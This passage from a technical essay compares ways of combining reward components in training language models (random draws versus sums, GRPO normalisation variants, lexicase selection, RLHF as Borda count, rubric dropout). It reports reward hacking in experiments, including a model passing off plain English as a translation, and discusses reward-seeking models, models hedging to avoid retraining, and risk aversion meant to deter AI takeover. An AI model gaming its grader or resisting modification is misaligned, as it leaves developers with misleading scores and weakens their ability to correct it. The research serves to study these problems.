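Reasoning about reward therefore spreads only if it already occurs sometimes and earns more reward on average than the alternative. In a single environment, specific habits can become dominant because they improve quickly. With many environments, a habit learned in one may be useless in the next, while the practice of working out what the grader rewards may transfer. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. The essay calls several of the toy model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that skill gained at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker do that task.

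In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several training pipelines and models, and hope its measurements will help test arguments, so far mostly qualitative, about why traits spread. If *Physics of RL* is right about variety, models trained on many kinds of task with many graders may be among the more likely to acquire a preference over reward.

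### Why training favours risk neutrality

If a model does seek reward, its attitude to risk is another trait that training can make more or less common, and the same expression applies. Suppose half of its responses to the blood-test prompt come from risk-neutral reasoning and half from the reasoning of the square-root agent. Under the lottery rule, the neutral reasoning leads to A, which earns 1 on average, and the cautious reasoning leads to C, which earns 0.8. The average update towards neutral reasoning is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the same as when the policy chose between A and C out of habit.

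Under the sum rule, both kinds of reasoning lead to A or B and earn exactly 1, so training puts no pressure on the model's attitude to risk. This complicates the case against the lottery. A hidden draw gives a risk-averse model a reason to compromise, but it also penalises the compromise, so enough training should remove the risk aversion. The sum gives such a model no reason to compromise on this menu, but it leaves the risk aversion unchanged.

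Training stops pushing the model toward risk neutrality once the model makes the choices that earn the most on average. An agent with utility x^a writes A whenever a is above about 0.76, so an agent with a = 0.8 makes the same choice from this menu as a risk-neutral one. Given a new choice between a sure 0.9 and an even chance of 2 or nothing, the agent with a = 0.8 takes the sure reward, although the gamble averages 1. Training would correct this only if the training data included such a choice.

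Some forms of selection don't favour risk neutrality. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses an evolutionary model from Brennan and Lo (2011), in which copies of an agent survive according to their rewards. All the copies face the same circumstances, so having many of them doesn't spread the risk. Suppose the copies face the blood-test prompt in each generation, one draw applies to all of them, and each leaves as many successors as it earns in reward.

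| What the copies write | Successors per copy, r₁ drawn | Successors per copy, r₂ drawn | Average | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Half A, half B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Long-run growth depends on the product of each generation's growth factor, so a factor of zero in any generation wipes out the population. Selection here favours an even mixture of A and B, which hedges across copies, though no copy needs to dislike risk. If each copy had its own random draw, a large population that wrote only A would do just as well.

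Policy-gradient training doesn't fit the growth model well, because its updates add up instead of multiplying. A draw that gives A no reward lowers the probability of A a little, and a later draw can restore it. The growth model fits better where developers repeatedly keep the versions of a model that did well and discard the rest.

### Choices outside training

Even a long run of training on gambles can leave the attitude to larger ones open. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) contains a striking example. Forethought is a research organisation, and the paper proposes making AI systems risk-averse in money and computing power, so that a system with bad goals would accept a modest, reliable income over a risky attempt to seize control. It considers an agent with the utility function

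$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where w is wealth in dollars and α is one millionth. This agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so on gambles of that size it is almost risk-neutral, and choosing the sure payment costs it 50 cents on average. Yet it prefers a 51% chance of $3.94 million to a 50% chance of any larger sum, including all the resources in the universe. Training on thousand-dollar gambles could hardly tell it apart from an agent that would take the second bet.

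Forethought advises against training systems to be risk-averse in points that the developer controls, because a system might learn to be cautious with points and still be close to risk-neutral in money. It seems equally possible that a model could be risk-neutral in reward after training and cautious with a customer's savings.

Højmark and colleagues also distinguish models that treat reward as an end in itself from those that pursue it to protect some other goal, for example to avoid modification. In the second case, the attitude to risk in reward depends on how reward serves the other goal. If such a model believes that its developers will retrain it whenever an episode earns less than 0.5, it will prefer C's certain 0.8 to A's even chance of 2 or 0. Where that choice lowers average reward, training discourages it, but the belief may remain and affect what the model does elsewhere.

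The period the model cares about also matters. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward on the current episode. Such a model has no reason to hedge across prompts, even under the sum rule. But the essay argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible, and a model with a longer view could hedge in this way.

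### What tests of language models have found

Experiments that offer language models gambles in words suggest that the models' attitudes to risk are easy to change. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 32 examples, each seen once. The model then chose cautiously between gambles and described itself as risk-averse when asked. In a 2026 experiment by Kristina Zhang and colleagues, models learned risk aversion from low-stakes gambles and were then given gambles with astronomically high stakes. Their caution carried over substantially but imperfectly across several training methods.

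Neither experiment tests the independence axiom. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues came closer to testing it in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and between lotteries over outcomes, and fitted a utility to each. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was nearer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. For an agent that obeys independence, the two would be equal. This would help the economists' case for a random draw, since a model that values lotteries this way gives honest answers to separable choices. But the agreement was approximate, and it leaves open whether the models are risk-averse.

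These experiments concern outcomes described in a prompt. A model may choose cautiously when asked about dollars because cautious answers are common in its training text, and still have no attitude to the score a grader gives its response. To measure risk aversion in reward, researchers would need something like the method of Højmark and colleagues with a different pair of beliefs. They would teach one copy of a model that both graders count, and another copy that only one grader, chosen at random, will count. If the second copy wrote more compromises, that would be evidence of the hedging that Ederer and colleagues predict for people.

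### Agents that ignore background risk

The economists' objection to the sum depends on a reward from one task changing how an agent sees the risks in another, which doesn't happen for some risk-averse agents. The utility function with α has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means the agent accepts the same bets whether it has one dollar or a million. Forethought relies on a stronger property that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have, which is that adding an independent gamble to all of an agent's options never changes its choice.

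The reason is that exponentials turn sums into products. For independent rewards X and Y,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha (X+Y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right]\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha Y}\right].$$

The agent's objective is to minimize this quantity. Y multiplies the quantity by the same positive number for every option for X, so the best X is the same whatever Y is.

Each task in the earlier pair offers a choice between a sure 0.4 and a coin flip for 1 or 0. A CARA agent with α = 2 values one coin flip the same as a sure 0.28, so it takes the 0.4 when it faces only one task. The table gives the sure amount that the agent values the same as each combination of choices when the rewards are added.

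| Choices | Independent coins | Opposite coins |
|---|---|---|
| Two sure rewards | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Two coin flips | 0.57 | 1.00 |

With independent coins, the CARA agent takes the sure reward both times, as it would if it faced each choice alone, whereas the square-root agent took one sure reward and one gamble. With opposite coins, the CARA agent takes both flips, because they are no longer independent and a loss on one is offset by a win on the other.

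For CARA agents with independent, separable components, the lottery rule can therefore create a problem that the sum rule doesn't have. Doubling the stakes makes such an agent more cautious relative to their size. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.2 and a coin flip for 1 or 0. It takes the coin flip when it faces one task, and also under the sum rule. Under the lottery rule, the choice is between a sure 0.4 and a coin flip for 2 or 0, which the agent values at 0.34, so it takes the sure reward.

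Reward components are often related, however, since several graders score the same response. In the earlier example, a model is 70% sure of its answer and earns one reward for correctness and another for stating its confidence honestly. A CARA agent with α = 0.5 would state 66% if only the confidence score counted. Under the sum rule it would state 57%, because a lower stated confidence scores better when the answer is wrong, which partly offsets the lost correctness reward. Under the lottery rule it would state 64%, because the draw removes this reason to hedge but raises the stakes, which makes the agent somewhat more cautious.

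The same property affects hedging across prompts. A risk-averse agent may refuse a single gamble but accept many repeats of it, because the results average out. But if a CARA agent would refuse each of a set of independent gambles alone, it also refuses the whole set.

### Payments that make risk aversion harmless

Developers who want a model to be averse to risk in money face a conflict, because reinforcement learning favours whatever has the highest average reward. Forethought resolves it with Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, or PARL, a proposed method in which the model receives actual payments during training and sees how much it has earned. The reward that drives the updates stays the same, while a formula sets the payments so that each reward raises the desired utility by a proportional amount. Without discounting, the condition is

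$$u(w_t) - u(w_{t-1}) = \beta\, r_t,$$

where w_t is the model's wealth after step t, r_t is the reward at that step and β is a positive constant. When these equations are added over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$u(w_T) = u(w_0) + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Expected utility is thus a constant plus β times expected total reward. Both rank all policies in the same order, so each update that raises average reward also brings the model closer to the desired attitude to money.

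With α = 0.01, β = 0.4 and no initial wealth, a reward of 1 pays about $51 and a reward of 2 pays about $161. If the model earns two rewards of 1 in succession, the second pays $110, because a richer CARA agent needs more money for the same gain in utility. Suppose the model can choose between a certain reward of 1.1, which pays $58, and an even chance of 2 or 0. A model that maximised its average income would take the gamble, which is worth $80 on average. Training favours the certain reward, because 1.1 is more than the gamble's average reward of 1, and so teaches the model to be cautious with money. Negative rewards become fines, and the developer has to cap rewards and wealth to keep the formula defined.

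PARL also removes the difference between the lottery rule and the sum rule for a model with exactly this utility function. Each response gets the same average reward under both rules, so with PARL it also has the same expected utility under both. The model would write A rather than C under either rule, even though it is risk-averse in dollars and a single response determines both scores. But a model more risk-averse than the formula assumes could still write C under the lottery rule.

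### When only two rewards are possible

PARL has no effect in an environment with only two possible returns, because the best policy there is the one most likely to earn the higher return, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Forethought treats this as a limitation, since many automatically checked tasks are pass or fail, but notes that developers usually add other reward terms, such as a penalty for length.

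An extra component can make the attitude to risk matter again. Suppose a long response is correct 82% of the time and a short one 50% of the time. If only correctness is rewarded, every agent that prefers more reward to less writes the long response. With a bonus of 0.3 for brevity, the long response averages 0.82 and the short one 0.80, so a risk-neutral agent still writes the long one. The square-root agent switches to the short response, with a utility of 0.84 against 0.82, because the bonus guarantees it some reward even when the answer is wrong. Under the lottery rule, it prefers the short response more strongly, with a utility of 0.74 against 0.58.

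For economists, the irrelevance of risk attitudes with two prizes was an opportunity. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961 that experimenters could pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used the idea in bargaining experiments in 1979. Under this binary lottery procedure, someone who earns a score s between 0 and 1 wins the prize with probability s. The expected utility is

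$$s\,u(\text{prize}) + (1-s)\,u(\text{nothing}),$$

which is linear in s however curved u may be. An expected-utility maximiser should therefore be risk-neutral in the score.

A developer could apply this to the summed reward. If each of the K scores lies between 0 and 1, the software gives a reward of K with probability R_sum/K and otherwise gives nothing, so the average is still R_sum. On the blood-test menu, A then has a 50% chance of a reward of 2 and C has a 40% chance. The square-root agent values these at 0.71 and 0.57, so it writes A. Under the lottery rule it writes C, because C's reward is 0.8 whichever component is drawn. C loses that certainty when the draw decides whether to give a reward instead of which score to use.

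The procedure is noisier, since the variance of C's reward rises from 0 to 0.96. To make the agent's attitude to risk irrelevant, the procedure also has to cover everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about its total over ten prompts, it can win anywhere from zero to ten prizes, so its attitude to risk matters again.

An agent that violates independence can still be risk-neutral in the score. If there is only one prize to win, a rank-dependent agent that multiplies the probabilities of a two-stage gamble is risk-neutral in this way, because it prefers the higher overall chance of winning. Multiplying the probabilities can, however, make such an agent answer dishonestly when an experimenter pays for one choice at random.

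People have not reliably behaved as the theory predicts. In 1999 Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink found that volunteers paid in lottery tickets departed further from risk neutrality than volunteers paid in money. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout ran a much simpler experiment in 2013 and got results closer to the theory. Their volunteers were generally risk-averse when choosing between money gambles, but payment in chances of a prize moved them significantly towards risk neutrality. The shift also appeared when volunteers made several choices and the experimenters paid for one at random.

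## Where training is not linear in reward

The two rules can train different policies even when the policy has no preferences about reward. The equivalence argument requires reward to enter every update as a plain multiplier, and several common training steps break that condition. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring response. Preference data record which of two responses was preferred, but not by how much.

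### One draw for the whole group

Suppose the software draws one component for each prompt and scores all the responses to that prompt on it. Write r_{k,i} for the score of response i on component k, and m_k and s_k for the mean and standard deviation of those scores within the group. Group normalisation cancels the lottery rule's factor of K, so the advantage is (r_{k,i} − m_k)/s_k, and its average over the draw is

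$$\bar{A}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - m_k}{s_k}.$$

Under the sum rule, with s for the standard deviation of the totals, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - m_k}{s}.$$

The sum rule therefore divides every component by the same number, while the lottery divides each component by its own spread.

Two existing methods also divide each component by its own spread, but without drawing one at random. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) normalises each component separately and adds the results, which gives exactly K times the lottery's average. GDPO (Liu and colleagues) does the same, then normalises again across the whole training batch. Each component's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the batch mean is already zero and the extra step only divides every advantage by the same number. The link to the lottery is calculated from these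 formulas and isn't reported in either paper. It holds exactly for the first update on a batch, and for later updates as long as GRPO's cap on changes in probability doesn't take effect.

For example, four responses might score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the first component and 0, 4, 0 and 4 on the second. The table gives their advantages, calculated with the standard deviation that divides by G.

| Scores (r₁, r₂) | Sum rule | r₁ drawn | r₂ drawn | Average, one draw per group | Average, a draw per response |
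|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.73 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.39 |
| (1, 4) | 1.21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| (0, 0) | −1.21 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.87 |
| (0, 4) | 0.73 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The sum rule makes (0, 4) more likely and (1, 0) less likely. With one component drawn at random per group, the average update changes neither probability, even though each response's average reward is the same under both rules.

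The last column shows the result when each response has its own draw. The scores in a group then mix both components on their original scales, so the larger component dominates again. In a very large group with equal numbers of these four responses, the mean and standard deviation hardly depend on any single draw. The average advantages become −0.46, 0.76, −0.76 and 0.46, about a third smaller in magnitude than under the sum rule. A separate draw for each response therefore mostly adds noise to the sum, while a shared draw changes what the policy learns.

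### What happens to the weights

Whether the shared draw helps in this example depends on why the second component goes up to 4. If the designer made it four times as large because it matters four times as much, then the sum correctly ranks (0, 4) higher, and the draw discards the designer's weights. If the 4 is an accident of the grader's scale, the draw corrects for it.

A designer who uses a shared draw can still set priorities by changing how often the software draws each component. Dividing each reward by its chance of selection, as plain policy gradient requires, has no effect here, so a component drawn twice as often gets twice the weight.

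Dividing by the spread also gives rare errors a lot of weight. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses have the correct format and 8 have the correct answer, including the badly formatted one. Under the sum rule with equal weights, the badly formatted response has a total of 1, the same as a well-formatted wrong answer. When the software normalises the components separately and then adds them, the badly formatted response gets an advantage of −2.87, while each wrong one gets −0.74. The formatting error outweighs the correct answer because no other response in the group has that error.

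On the blood-test menu, the shared draw weakens the pressure against compromise. In the group with A, B and C once each, C had an advantage of −1.15 under the sum rule, because the three totals are nearly equal and dividing by their small spread magnifies C's shortfall of 0.2. The separate components vary much more, so C's average advantage with a shared draw is only −0.13. A's average is 0.07, but any single draw gives it either 1.06 or −0.93. The draw still favours A and B over C on average, though a training run might need many groups before the preference stood out from the noise.

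MO-GRPO produces the same average update as drawing one reward component at random, without the noise, but it requires running every grader on every response. Drawing at random is therefore useful for much the same reason as in plain policy gradient, which is that it requires less grading.

### Experiments with separate normalisation

None of the experiments on MO-GRPO or GDPO used a draw, but they show where the lottery's average update would tend to lead.

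Ichihara and colleagues prove that when components are uncorrelated and groups are large, a component's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals the component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the four-response example, this gives 0.24 for the first component and 0.97 for the second. Normalising each component separately gives 0.71 for both.

They then trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese is to read. The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, so text with no Japanese in it avoids the penalty. Llama-3.2-3B learned to exploit this when trained with GRPO on the sum of the two scores. One of its "translations" was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. In comparisons judged by a language model, the GRPO version beat the untrained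 model only 36% of the time, while the MO-GRPO version beat it 69% of the time. With two other models, training on the summed reward did improve on the untrained model, though by less than MO-GRPO did.

Liu and colleagues have a different complaint, that GRPO produces too many ties. If two responses each receive two pass-or-fail scores, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, −0.71 and 0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by G − 1). Before its batch step, GDPO makes the gap between the advantages twice as large when one response wins on both scores as when it wins on only one. A shared draw also does this on average, because a response that wins on only one score gains nothing when the software draws the other.

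Their main results compare GRPO on the sum with GDPO. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the length limit was 4,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calls | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
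| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The tool-calling figures average five runs. The AIME set has thirty questions, so a three-point gap is about one question. On easier mathematics tests, GRPO sometimes scored slightly higher than GDPO. The 1.5B model's gain of 6.3 points is harder to dismiss. That model's correctness score began to fall after about 400 training steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

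Normalising the rewards separately didn't stop the model from learning the easy one first. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5B model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points in the comparisons that Liu and colleagues quote. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this gating, the 7B model trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above the untrained model, with 12.3% of answers over the length limit. With GRPO and the same gating, it reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. Reward design and normalisation seem to be separate problems, which fits the finding in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that MO-GRPO also collapsed to bare answers.

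As a control, Liu and colleagues also ran GRPO on the tool-calling task without dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the advantage linear in reward, so a shared draw and the sum would give the same average update. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to that of ordinary GRPO, but the model scored 0% on format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1. Whatever the cause, this is the most awkward result for the equivalence argument, because a developer may not want to use the setting in which the two rules agree.

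Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple also use separate normalisation, in *BalCapRL*, to train models that describe images, scoring each description for accuracy, coverage and fluency. They prove that GRPO on the sum can't distinguish responses with equal totals, however different their components, and treat this as lost information. But if the designer wants to maximise the sum, two responses with equal totals are equally good, and any difference between their advantages under separate normalisation comes from how the rest of the group scored.

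In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reward a model for being correct and for writing many tokens at once. Normalising the two rewards separately gave them fewer near-ties and steadier training. They still had to throw out prompts where every sampled answer was wrong, because on those prompts the model was rewarded only for speed. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) use GDPO to train a model that turns recorded notes into music programs. They normalise faithfulness and readability separately, but penalise both if the program doesn't run.

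### Keeping the best of several responses

Developers can also improve a model by sampling several responses to a prompt and training it on the best one. That is the response with the highest total under the sum rule, or the highest score on the drawn component under the lottery rule.

Response E is a good paragraph about the blood test that both graders score 0.6. Its total is 1.2, against 1 for A and B, so plain policy gradient would favour E under either rule. If the software samples A, B and E and keeps the one with the highest total, it keeps E. If it draws a component first, it keeps A when it draws thoroughness and B when it draws brevity, but never E.

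The equality fails because choosing a maximum isn't a linear operation. Under the lottery rule, the response that wins the draw earns 2, which beats the alternative's 1.2, though its average reward over both possible draws is only 1. Training on it therefore teaches the policy to write responses that are worth less by the designer's measure.

How much this matters depends on the number of samples. The table shows how often the software keeps E when a policy writes A, B and E equally often.

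| Responses sampled | Highest total | Highest on a drawn component |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% |
| 8 | 96% | 4% |

With two samples, the draw keeps E as often as the policy writes it, so training doesn't make E more or less common. With more samples, at least one is likely to be an A or a B, and E disappears. A draw encouraged compromise in the risk-averse worker described by Ederer and colleagues, but here it eliminates even good compromises.

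### Lexicase selection

Researchers in evolutionary computing have used a similar rule since 2012. In genetic programming, software keeps a population of small programs, tests each on many cases, and uses the better ones as parents of the next generation. The traditional method adds up each program's errors and then uses tournament selection, which picks a few programs at random and makes the one with the lowest total a parent.

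Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, describe lexicase selection, an alternative that never adds up the errors. To choose each parent, the software shuffles the test cases and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case. It then filters the survivors on the second case, and so on until one program is left. If the cases run out first, it picks a survivor at random. When one program is strictly best on the first case, selection stops there, which is the same as keeping the best response on one randomly drawn reward component.

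Helmuth and colleagues argue that this suits "uncompromising" problems, where a solution must do as well as possible on every case. Most ordinary programming tasks are like this, since a program that counts words correctly in only most files isn't much use. The table shows how often each method found a program with no errors.

| Problem | Runs | Lexicase | Best tournament on summed error |
|---|---|---|---|
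| First algebra problem | 100 | 99% | 7% |
| Second algebra problem | 100 | 100% | 26% |
| Circuit that multiplies 3-bit numbers | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Factorial function | 100 | 51% | 0% |
| Counting characters, words and lines | 200 | 5.5% | 0% |

On the factorial problem, the errors on large numbers can outweigh the rest, much as a high-variance component does in GRPO. Only one of 400 runs succeeded with the best of three formulas for rescaling the errors before adding them, so scale explains little of the gap.

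The main explanation is that lexicase selection preserves specialists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five programs and four cases. The program with the highest average error becomes a parent a quarter of the time, because it alone is best on one case. Another program ties for the lowest average error but is never chosen, because it isn't uniquely good at anything. A specialist can pass on a working piece that a later program combines with others. When Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020) prevented lexicase from selecting specialists, both its performance and the population's diversity fell.

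That argument works only if an all-round solution exists. If the agent could combine A's thoroughness with B's brevity, A and B would be useful steps towards (1, 1), but the blood-test menu has no such option. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) proves that lexicase selection picks only "corners" of the Pareto front, meaning undominated programs that are also best on at least one case. E is undominated but isn't best on any case, so lexicase selection would never pick it. *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (2024) cites a test with conflicting objectives where lexicase did well, but not nearly as well as an algorithm designed to keep the whole front.

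When scores vary continuously, ties are rare, so strict lexicase usually consults only one case. The common remedy is epsilon-lexicase, which keeps every candidate within a tolerance of the best score. The tolerance for each case is the median distance of the scores from their own median. With A, B and E, the thoroughness scores are 1, 0 and 0.6, so the tolerance is 0.4. A and E survive, and E then wins on brevity. E also wins when brevity comes first, so this version always picks E, the good compromise that strict lexicase rejects. If the original C, a bad compromise, replaces E, the tolerance is again 0.4, but C's score of 0.4 is too far from 1 to survive, and the method picks A or B.

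Another variant, DALex, combines the two rules by weighting the cases at random and adding up the weighted errors. If the weight on thoroughness were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest on brevity, E would win whenever that weight fell between 0.4 and 0.6, which would happen a fifth of the time.

Some evolutionary systems now use language models to write the candidate programs, and repetitive output is a known problem. Lexicase would be a natural way to keep the population varied, but Geiger and colleagues call it "underexplored" in this setting. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), for example, chooses parents based on their overall fitness and how many offspring they already have.

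### Preference labels as a lottery

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses instead of scoring them directly, and a second model learns a reward that predicts which one they will choose. Each comparison usually comes from one person with one set of priorities, so when the data is collected, something like a random draw already determines which priorities are used to judge each pair.

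Sometimes the draw is explicit, as in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic that combines two sets of comparisons of about equal size. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response for one set and the less harmful response for the other. A reward model trained on both sets isn't given the criterion the annotator used for each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and works out what a reward model learns from comparisons that lack it.

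The standard model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that a response with reward u(a) beats one with reward u(b) with probability 1/(1 + e^{u(b) − u(a)}). If every pair is equally common and there is no limit on the data, the best fit satisfies

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,u(b) - u(a)}} = \sum_{b} p(a, b),$$

where p(a, b) is the share of annotators who actually choose a over b. In other words, the predicted number of wins for each response must match the real number. The left side rises with u(a), so the response with more wins gets the higher reward. Ranking candidates by their wins against all the others is an old voting rule, the Borda count, so RLHF with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count.

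On the blood-test menu, suppose that half the annotators judge only thoroughness and half judge only brevity. A beats B half the time. E beats A only with the annotators who value brevity, and beats B only with those who value thoroughness. Every response wins half of its comparisons, so the reward model rates all three equally. It would do the same whether E scored 0.1 or 0.9 with each grader, because a comparison records only which response scored higher. A lottery over numerical rewards preserves the average because it keeps the size of the drawn score.

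Training on comparisons can favor the response with the lower average reward, because it ignores how strongly each person prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer ones. If the information is worth 10 to one student in five and −1 to each of the others, it is worth 1.2 on average. But it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

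### A reward model that plays safe

One of their simulations is directly relevant to hedging. Responses are numbered from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone. A response at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip that applies to both responses in a comparison. The average value of every response therefore equals its number, and a risk-neutral designer would want the response at 1.

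The learned reward closely followed the Borda count instead. By this count, the response at 1 wins only 55% of its comparisons, the same as the response at 0.45, while responses just below 0.8 win nearly 90%. A policy trained on this reward would write the safe response just below 0.8. It would look risk-averse, but the caution would come entirely from the reward model.

Borda can also favor risky responses. A response that is slightly better for 60% of people and disastrous for the rest wins 60% of its comparisons against a safe alternative. The rule doesn't account for how much better or worse a response is for each person, so it can favor the cautious or the risky response, depending on which the majority prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. They also show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of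 independent noise to every response, the reward model does rank responses by their average value.

The consequences were tested on HH-RLHF with prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

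| Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, learning a range of rewards | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by the low end of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the proposed remedy, which predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. Helpful but harmful answers have a wide range because the two groups of annotators disagree about them, so judging each answer by the bottom of its range penalises these answers. The developers add this risk aversion on purpose, to get the compromise they want. The experiment is weaker evidence about Borda itself, because averaging numerical scores for helpfulness and harmlessness might also have favoured some very helpful harmful answers.

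### Honest annotators

Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would favour red even though three of the five prefer blue. If those three pretend to like red least, red's wins fall to 4 and green's rise to 5, so blue comes first with 6.

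The economists' remedy also works here. If the developer picked one person at random and adopted that person's favourite colour, lying could only hurt the liar. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a lie-proof method. The rule prevents useful lies only if the random draw decides the outcome. In RLHF, chance decides only who labels which pair, and the reward model then combines everyone's answers, so the randomness gives no protection. Random dictatorship also has the same weakness as best-of-n with a draw. If half the annotators want thoroughness and half want brevity, it produces A or B and never E.

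Later work has mostly asked how much the Borda result matters and what could replace it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) matches common training objectives to voting rules and notes that Borda-like ones can reject an option, such as blue, that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. *Jackpot!* proposes a rule that gives each response a probability so that no other mixture of responses would beat the chosen mixture by majority. With the five voters, it would always choose blue. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how much average value a training method can lose when it uses only comparisons. The question is still open, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists a reply whose title describes RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

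When a developer knows which standard each annotator used, as with HH-RLHF, a simpler remedy is to train a separate reward model on each set of labels. This recovers the individual reward components, so the developer can add them, gate them or pick one at random. But often nobody has recorded the standard, because two annotators have read the same instructions differently without knowing it.

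## What happened when models were scored on a random part of their reward

Two experiments in 2026 trained language models while randomly leaving out part of the reward, with conflicting results. In one, this limited reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the other, models sacrificed correctness almost completely, whether or not part of the reward was left out.

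### Dropping part of a rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Scale AI and four American universities, concerns a weakness of fixed rubrics. Many criteria, such as "uses clear language", are generic and recur across a whole dataset. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains.

At every training step, the software leaves out a random part of each rubric and scores all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. In these experiments, the model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and the software always kept at least three criteria. A second language model still grades every criterion, so the method does not reduce the amount of grading.

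The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The medical training rubrics had about 30 criteria on average, and the science ones about 27. They tested the models on different questions and rubrics, using 1,000 medical prompts from HealthBench-Hard, with criteria written by physicians, and 368 science questions from ResearchQA.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged the responses during training. Every 20 steps, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about twenty times as much, also graded the test responses. The researchers looked for two signs of hacking, a widening gap between the two judges' scores and a growing share of criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met but Sonnet did not.

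Both signs appeared when the 8B model trained on full medical rubrics. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. On science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

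The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Test and model | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
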